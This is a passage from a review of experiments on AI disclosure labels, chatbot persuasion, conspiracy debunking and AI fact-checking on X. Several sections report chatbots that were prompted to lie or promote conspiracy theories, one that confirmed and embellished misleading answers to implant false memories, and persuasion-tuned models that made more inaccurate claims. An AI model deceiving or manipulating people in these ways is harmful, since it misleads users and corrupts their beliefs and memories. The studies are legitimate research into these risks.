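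The preprint's confidence intervals indicate how large an effect on support the experiment could have missed. People who saw the AI label ended up 1.04 points less supportive than those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more), and 0.11 points more supportive than those who saw no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The comparison with no label is more useful for policy, because a law requiring AI labels would leave human writing unmarked. On these figures, such a label would probably reduce an AI message's persuasive effect by less than a fifth, and quite possibly not at all.

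Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label. The gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The exclusions weaken this evidence because they removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Someone who suspects that a supposed expert is really a machine is probably more sceptical than average, so removing more of these people could make the human label look more persuasive. The preprint also reports that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, but the published abstract lists age among the characteristics that made no difference.

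The table puts these results on a common footing. Changes are percentages of the length of each scale.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Rated accuracy | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of tag | Human tag | −2.5% | Trust in the reporter −18% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both kinds | Human tag | −4.8% | Trust in the reporter −16% |
| Wang and colleagues | No label | −4.1% | Interest −3.2%; support unchanged |
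| Gallegos and colleagues | Human label or no label | No significant change | Support and sharing unchanged |

The simplest explanation for how ratings can fall while opinions seem unchanged is that the effect on opinions is too small to detect. Suppose a reader who rates a message's accuracy 10 points lower, out of 100, is persuaded by 2 points less. A label that lowers perceived accuracy by 4 points would then reduce persuasion by 0.8 points. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points, so they would probably have missed an effect that small.

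People may also be persuaded mostly by the reasons in a message, in which case an AI label would have little effect on its persuasiveness. When they are asked whether the message is accurate, however, they have to judge the message itself, and who wrote it seems an obvious thing to consider. Gallegos and colleagues lean towards an explanation of this kind. They had told GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and they suspect that an AI label would make a message built on personal stories less persuasive. People might feel cheated by a personal story that nobody had lived.

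Wang and colleagues propose instead that support for a policy depends on stable political leanings, which one article will hardly change. That may be true of basic income, but it can't explain the American result, since support there changed by nearly 10 points and the label still made no difference.

It is also unclear why Gallegos and colleagues found no loss of perceived accuracy when the British experiment did. Their label called the AI an "expert", which may have prevented the usual loss. Very few real labels do this, so their experiment would be worth repeating with a plain "AI-generated" label.

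### Can a label make people believe falsehoods more?

So far, the labels have at worst been a small problem for truthful publishers. More worryingly, an experiment on Chinese social media posts, run between March and May 2024, found that an AI label made people believe true posts less and false posts more.

The researchers used GPT-4 to turn health rumours debunked by an official Chinese website into posts in the style of Weibo, a platform similar to X. Some posts gave the correct information and others repeated the rumour. Each of 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts, four true and four false, on a five-point scale. Any post could appear with or without a red notice at the top saying that its content "was detected as being generated by AI".

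The researchers support their claim about false posts with a coefficient of −0.922, which is easy to misread. Their regression uses labelled true posts as its baseline, and −0.922 is an interaction, meaning that it measures how much the effect of the label differs between true and false posts. To get the effect on false posts alone, one has to add up the coefficients for each kind of post:

| | No label | AI label | Effect of the label |
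|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 0.209 | 0 | −0.209 |
| False posts | −0.626 | 0.087 | +0.713 |
| True minus false | 0.835 | −0.087 | −0.922 |

The label therefore raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points, which confirms the direction of the claim. That is 18% of the scale, a very large effect for this field. People rated true posts well above false ones when there was no label, but rated the two about the same when there was one.

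A separate analysis by topic found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied a lot. For posts about food safety, the label raised belief in falsehoods by 1.05 points among people with average attitudes to AI, and by 0.69 even among those with rather negative attitudes. The researchers do not give the same breakdown for false posts about disease. If the two topics count equally towards the overall figure, the label would have raised belief in the disease posts by only about 0.4 points.

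There are good reasons to wait for a replication before relying on this result. The experiment used only four false posts, so one or two unusual ones could have a large effect, although the researchers checked for differences between posts and found little. In a pretest, 50 people rated the chosen false posts at no more than 2.5 out of 5 on average and the true ones above 3.5. It is hard to see why a red notice beginning with "Attention" would close a gap that wide. Longoni and colleagues, with at least five times as many false items and nine times as many people, found that an AI tag lowered belief in false news at least as much as in true news.

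To explain the result, the researchers suggest that the machine heuristic makes false posts seem objective, especially in China, where attitudes to AI are favourable, while an image of AI as cold and mechanical counts against true posts. But the heuristic applies to anything a machine wrote, so it should have helped the true posts too. The experiment also had no participants from other countries, so it can't show that Chinese attitudes were responsible.

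### Good arguments, bad arguments and the human label

The participants in *Label Over Logic?*, which varied the stated source of sound and faulty arguments, read a short introduction to logical fallacies and then rated the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a sweeping generalisation from one or two cases. Sound comments scored about 3.8 on average whatever the stated source. The scores for fallacious comments varied a great deal:

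| Stated source | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None given | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The human label made people more lenient towards bad arguments. With the AI label, they were just as harsh as when they knew nothing about the author (bottom row). The gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points with no source and 1.3 with the AI label, but only 0.5 with the human one. An experimenter who had compared only the human and AI labels might have concluded instead that people are harsh on an AI's bad arguments.

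Longoni and colleagues compared AI tags with human tags, so some of the AI penalty they measured may have been a bonus for human reporters. But the British experiment found a penalty even compared with no label, so a bonus for humans can't fully explain it.

The results partly support the prediction that labels matter less when readers can see the reasons for a claim. The label made no difference for sound comments, but it did for fallacious ones, perhaps because many readers sensed that something was wrong, were not sure what it was, and relied on the source to decide. People who saw either of the two most human labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they read less critically.

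A one-line label moved ratings of fallacious comments by about 0.8 points out of 5, many times the effect that the same contrast had on Longoni and colleagues' headlines. Judging logic is hard, and people may rely more on the source when they struggle. The size of the effect should be treated with some caution, because readers outside the laboratory don't get a lesson on fallacies followed by a set of comments, half of them flawed. When three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the same comments, the stated source made almost no difference.

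### The wording of the label

Wittenberg and colleagues compared different labels on images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several labels beneath the image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed what the post implied.

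Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a notice that an image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The two warnings together lowered belief by no more than the sum of their separate effects, and possibly by less.

The plain "AI-generated" label, however, had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, while "False" and "Manipulated" both made them less willing to share it. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake photograph therefore probably needs to say more than that it is AI-generated.

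All the images in these experiments were misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Real platforms also put "AI-generated" on harmless illustrations and accurate charts, which would presumably lose credibility too. Participants said the "AI-generated" label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it describes only how an image was made. A "misleading" label avoids discrediting accurate images if the platform applies it correctly, but someone has to check the claim first, because detecting that an AI made an image doesn't establish whether it is misleading.

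For text, it matters how much of the work readers think the AI did. Merle, Krueger and Schneider tested three labels on the same fashion story with 415 Americans. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, readers found the story less credible when it was labelled "AI-generated" than when it was labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The label did not change how credible they found the publisher. Every participant saw one of the three labels, so the experiment can't show whether "AI-influenced" lowers credibility compared with no label.

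Participants in *Label Over Logic?* made a similar distinction. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that an AI had polished a person's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined an AI's ideas. Liçenji and Hoxha also found that scepticism was more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and didn't mention human oversight. These findings fit Altay and Gilardi's explanation of why an AI label without further detail lowers belief.

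It also gives publishers a reason to write "AI-assisted" wherever they can. The phrase could cover both a reporter who checked her spelling with a chatbot and an editor who changed two words of an AI's draft. Readers who accept the label may be less critical, since people were as lenient towards fallacies from a "human with AI assistance" as towards those from a human alone.

A publisher could avoid the penalty by not disclosing that it used AI, but this is risky. In an experiment with health messages, Long and colleagues found that a source lost more credibility when people learned afterwards that it had used AI than when it told them at the start. However, people who were told at the start learned less from the messages than people who found out later or never heard about AI.

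## What people believe after talking with a chatbot, and for how long

A chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to a person's objections within seconds, often with several facts the person had never heard. Experiments have found that such conversations change people's minds more than written messages do, and that they can lead people towards or away from the truth.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with written messages as part of a study of 19 language models and 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with a model that argued for one side or reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 points more than a message it wrote, which made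 the conversation 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%.

The conversations averaged seven turns, so the people who chatted probably also read far more than 200 words. We can't tell from this comparison how much they were persuaded by the replies to their own objections and how much by the extra material.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had been too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither set of reasons. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change these beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy needs such as a desire for certainty or control.

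Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The model was given the participant's reasons and then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated subject. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

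In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group. In the discussion group, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The difference in a second experiment was 12.3 points. Belief fell by 10.6 points even among people who believed in fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. The effect was smallest, at 5.8 points, among people who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world.

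People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even among those with minimal trust in it, the typical estimated drop in belief was about 10 points.

In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show an overall drop in belief of about 20%. The figures above for each experiment come from the original analysis, so they may be slightly off.

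Other datasets also support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory took part in a similar experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Debunking conversations substantially reduced their belief and improved opinions of Jews among participants who had initially viewed them unfavourably.

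### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people change their minds more easily when told they are talking to an AI, which belongs to no party and won't judge them for having been wrong. GPT-4o argued with 955 people, some of whom were told it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience. Which of the two participants were told made no significant difference.

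In the expert group, 45% of participants later wrote comments showing they thought their partner was human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The drop in conspiracy belief was smaller than in Costello and colleagues' main experiments, but close to the 11 points they found in an extra experiment that used the same supplier, whose participants tend to be less attentive.

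*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4, with a different result. Its 554 participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Their belief fell 7.9 points more than a control group's when they knew they were debating an AI, and 13.8 points more when they thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

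Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, partly because of the machine heuristic. But participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and felt the AI threatened their self-image more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also suggests that neutrality matters. When researchers led people to see a chatbot as politically biased, it persuaded them less, and they trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less afterward.

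Some of the gap in the COVID-19 experiment may come from excluding people from the analysis. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and they had no equivalent test for the AI group. If they had kept those 87, and those people had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, the human label's lead would have shrunk from about 6 points to about 4. The researchers also had Claude write in a human-sounding and less polite style for both groups, which may have seemed odd to people who knew it was an AI.

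Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Either could be true. The AI label did not reduce the chatbot's effect in one experiment but reduced it by almost half in the other, so the mild effect of labels on written messages does not reliably predict their effect in conversation.

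### Why chatbots are persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or giving as many facts as possible. The instruction to give facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values persuaded less than this basic instruction. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

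*Just the facts*, by the same researchers as the original conspiracy study, reached a similar conclusion after testing eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. Most of the changes made little difference. But the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without offering counterevidence, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026).

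Giving the model personal information about the participant, such as age, politics or initial opinion, added less than one point to its effect on political opinions. Every model could still tailor its replies to what the participant typed, so the experiment measured only the effect of having this information in advance, not of tailoring in general.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the amount of information matters. It compares recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with several kinds of human persuader. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinions on UK policies, relative to a chat about something unrelated. The "top performers" are the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international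 competition, and they helped to choose the topics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to type a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typical length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They imposed both limits together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The result may not apply to in-person debates, because people talk several times faster than they type.

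The coached debaters practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place. They then made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At the 2025 study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would add only about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect. The debaters actually gained 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

The AI was also better at getting people to act. It raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did in the same kind of text chat.

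These claims are not always true. In the 2025 study, language models and professional fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model that has to produce 25 supporting claims runs out of accurate ones. Users would find the errors hard to notice, since checking even a few claims would take longer than the conversation.

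### When the chatbot argues for something false

If people are persuaded by what looks like evidence, a chatbot that invents evidence should persuade them too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory.

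The models both raised and lowered belief in the conspiracy theory, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive across the models tested. People rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards.

Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguments for one. Debunking conversations also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading conversations had little effect on them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that much of its success had depended on falsehoods. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote conspiracies, but the other models' standard safeguards had not stopped them from doing so.

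A chatbot can also distort people's memory of something they saw themselves. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Participants in three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of these was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

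One group answered the questions on an ordinary form, and a second answered a chatbot that only read them out. A third used a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with each answer and elaborate on it. If a witness said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. The control group skipped the questions. All four groups then took a memory test.

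| Group | False memories out of 5, straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language-model chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People who talked with the language-model chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as the control group. On average, they misremembered 1.82 of the five planted details, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe this figure as the share of users who were misled, but more than 36.4% of users may have misremembered at least one detail.

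The scripted chatbot did not do significantly more damage than the form, so being questioned by a machine was probably not the problem. The praise and the invented details are more likely causes. Commercial chatbots aren't usually instructed to agree with everything, but one that tends to agree with its users could have a weaker version of the same effect.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with text more directly. Its 180 participants read an article and then either did nothing further, read an honest or a misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. The experiment was small, with about 36 people in each of the five groups if the groups were equal in size, but its result agrees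 with the research on political opinions, in which a conversation had more influence than a page of text.

### How long the change lasts if nobody corrects it

Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes of the conversation. Three also tested people again later, and the beliefs faded at very different rates.

| Study | Model | What changed | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
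| Costello and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Almost all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o | Opinion on a political issue | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chan and colleagues | Unnamed language model | Memory of a video | 1 week | About 64% |

Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in their first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief at two months differed by 0.03 points from its level right after the conversation, with a margin of error of a little over 2 points. About one in seven people did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the average effect would have been 12.7 points. This persistence also makes it less likely that participants had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had to remember to do it again two months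 later.

Changes in political opinion may fade faster because people keep hearing new arguments about current policies. Few people come across new evidence about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which Ballot and colleagues identify as the most common topic in the conspiracy study. The chatbot in that study also addressed each person's own reasons for the belief, and someone who has seen their best evidence refuted may have little reason to return to it. No study has tested either explanation by varying the topic and the method separately.

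The 64% for false memories is the share of the gap between chatbot users and the control group that remained after a week, calculated from Chan and colleagues' averages. Users of the language-model chatbot had 1.28 more false memories than the control group at first and 0.82 more a week later. The gap shrank because the control group's errors nearly doubled, presumably because people were forgetting the video. Chan and colleagues instead report that the chatbot users' false memories remained constant, which is true of the raw number. Those users were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

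Researchers have less evidence about how long false beliefs last than about true ones, partly because a long test would leave participants misinformed for months. False beliefs may not last as long as the effects of the debunkings did. Someone who has given up a conspiracy theory will mostly encounter information that supports the change, while someone who has just adopted one may soon encounter information against it. If the subject is obscure, they may never encounter any.

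### More accurate with the chatbot, but not without it

Rani and colleagues tested over four weeks whether discussing news stories with a chatbot helps people learn to spot false ones on their own. In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

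The conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. On the new items, however, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. People became worse at telling real news from fake, almost entirely because they accepted more fake items. The researchers' trend estimate implies that accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

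Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot. That is possible, but every participant used it, so there was no comparison group that took the same test for four weeks without AI. Boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell less over the month, by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people didn't learn to spot fakes, but weaker evidence that the chatbot made them worse at it.

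The gains with the chatbot are also probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers first tried the system on 55 news items and dropped the six it got wrong. In the experiment, it therefore argued for the right answer. Participants who began with the wrong answer switched in 81% of conversations. If the six items had stayed in, many might have been just as willing to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

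The style of the conversation may affect what people learn. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they received help, and those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. But the researchers tested many correlations, so these could be due to chance, and people who were already good at the task may have led the chatbot to ask more questions. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers would test whether the style itself makes a difference.

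## Chatbots as fact-checkers in public arguments

The chatbots in those experiments talked privately with one person at a time, but Grok's replies on X appear in public arguments, where both sides can use them. Whether this leaves people better informed depends on how often the replies are right and how much people believe the wrong ones.

### From a question to a verdict

Someone who doubts a post on X, or wants to embarrass its author, replies with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts an answer under the question. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges of all kinds from the bot's first three months on X, in spring 2025. People who wanted a claim verified typically asked about six hours after the post appeared, and Grok typically answered a request in under three minutes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which covers 47,899 requests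 for verification, reports a typical wait of 59 seconds by early 2026.

Chatbots usually give little evidence for their answers. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. About a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no real question.

Few people see the reply itself. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. But that figure doesn't count people who see a screenshot of the reply or hear it quoted in another argument. They get the claim, attributed to an AI, without the original thread, as happened with Grok's false location for the photograph of the girl in Gaza. The That's Nonsense article *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* describes a similar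 rumour, that the broadcaster MSNBC had used footage from 2017 to show a protest in 2025. Users treated Grok's verdict as settling the matter, although the trees in the footage had visibly different amounts of foliage from those in film of the 2017 march.

Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, trains people to leave a doubtful post and look for reliable sources elsewhere. He told Al Jazeera that he now sees people doing the opposite with Grok (*As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*).

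### Who asks, and how often the answers match a fact-checker's

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots with accounts there, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. A revised version of the paper, from September 2026, lowers the count to 1,555,275.

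People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or groups of ordinary people found the same imbalance, so it is probably not specific to the bots. Grok's ratings also suggest that it doesn't simply favor the party that uses it most.

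The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6% of them, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Someone who tagged both bots on such a post could show people whichever verdict they preferred.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts, and the revised version covers 188:

| Comparison | Posts | Agreement |
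|---|---|---|
| Grok with human fact-checkers | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity with human fact-checkers | 100 | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok-3 with human fact-checkers (revised version) | 188 | 57.9% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other (revised version) | 188 | 59.3% |

If two professional fact-checkers agree on only about six posts in ten, many of the posts must be hard to classify, perhaps because they exaggerate something true. The first row therefore shouldn't be read as an error rate of 45.5%. On the revised figures, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker would have. In the first version, the Grok models that outside developers can build into their own software did better than the public account, and not significantly worse than the humans.

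But if a post is hard to classify, a flat verdict of true or false is likely to mislead people, whoever gives it. Grok gave flat verdicts on most of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren had its answer, rating 40% true and 38% false. It gave a mixed verdict on only 20%. The actual share of mixed verdicts may be lower, because the language model that classified Grok's answers used that category more often than human coders did.

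### Do the verdicts make people's beliefs more accurate?

Renault and colleagues tested the bots' fact-checks in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. People who saw the fact-checks came to hold more accurate beliefs, with a shift about as large as in studies of professional fact-checking. This result is much better than we would expect given how few Americans told AP-NORC that an AI's verification would persuade them.

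However, participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's name is always visible on X, so responses to its fact-checks there probably split along party lines too.

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT in March 2023 about 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They tested its answers on 2,159 Americans, some of whom said whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's under every headline, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

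ChatGPT judged 21 of the 40 headlines correctly and 4 incorrectly, and gave no definite verdict on the other 15. Yet people who saw its fact-checks under every headline were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw none. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 higher). The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

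Breaking the result down by verdict shows where the harm came from:

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in the share of people who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 points |

ChatGPT rejected four of the 20 true headlines, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It was unsure about two of the 20 false ones, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost.

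ChatGPT's 18 correct rejections of false headlines didn't make up for this, presumably because participants had already dismissed most of the false headlines they were ever going to dismiss. The human fact-checks didn't do much for false headlines either. Of their 18.1-point benefit, 15.6 points came from making people believe true headlines more. A fact-checker could therefore help mainly by confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only 3 out of 20.

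The "unsure" verdicts misled people differently. Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true, so a reader who knew its record would have been right to treat "unsure" as evidence that a headline was true. By the arithmetic used earlier for sources, ChatGPT was 6.5 times as likely to be unsure about a true headline as about a false one. Participants never learned this record, but they saw ChatGPT reject more than half the headlines outright, so "unsure" may have seemed like mild approval by comparison. The wording may also have contributed, since these answers often began with a statement that the claim was possible. But only two of the "unsure" headlines were false, so the effect may be due more to those particular headlines than to expressions of doubt in general.

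The comparison with human fact-checks doesn't show that people ignore AI. One of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks, which were always correct and began by stating plainly whether the claim was true. The researchers also collected the data on human fact-checks a year later. An AI that was always right and equally clear might have done just as well. Bobek and colleagues cite an experiment by Chae and Tewksbury in which knowing that an AI was involved did not make fact-checks less persuasive.

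### Newer chatbots, and what happens when they are wrong

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested chatbots that could search the web, which ChatGPT could not do in March 2023. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, instructing one to reflect left-leaning views and use left-leaning news outlets, and the other to reflect right-leaning views and use right-leaning outlets. In two experiments with 705 Americans in total, each participant rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed them with a chatbot, and rated them again. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

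The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. People followed them when they were right, and often when they were wrong:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
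| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly calling a true headline false reduced people's trust in it about as much as correctly calling it true increased it. People were less swayed when a chatbot called a false headline true. The verdict "unverifiable" made people trust false headlines less, whereas ChatGPT's "unsure" had made people believe them more. The wording may explain this difference, because "unverifiable" sounds like criticism of the headline, while "it is possible" sounds like support for it.

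The chatbots' political slant made no difference to how far people's trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines it had a small effect, mostly when a chatbot seemed to vouch for a headline that favoured the side it opposed. This seems to conflict with the split over Grok, but the participants had never encountered these chatbots before, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Grok and of Elon Musk.

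No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from people guessing that the researchers wanted to see a change. The chatbots also had an advantage over Grok because they had to consult established fact-checking sites where possible.

That advantage may be large. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which averages performance across the six verdicts and runs from 0 to 1. Standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied only on what they had learned in training. Models that reason at length before answering scored little higher. Web search raised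 the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with it and rarely cited any sources.

When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best reached 0.90. The researchers conclude that models can reason well enough but lack the right information. However, the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the matching summary was among those supplied at least 96% of the time, so a model could score highly by finding it and copying the verdict. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better without help, but the test still shows how much easier fact-checking becomes once a person has investigated the claim and published the answer.

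### Breaking news

People most want an answer in the first hours of a news story, when nobody has published one. DeVerna and colleagues called this the "breaking news problem" in their 2024 paper, after noticing that ChatGPT did worse on true headlines than on false ones, and that the true headlines tended to be more recent.

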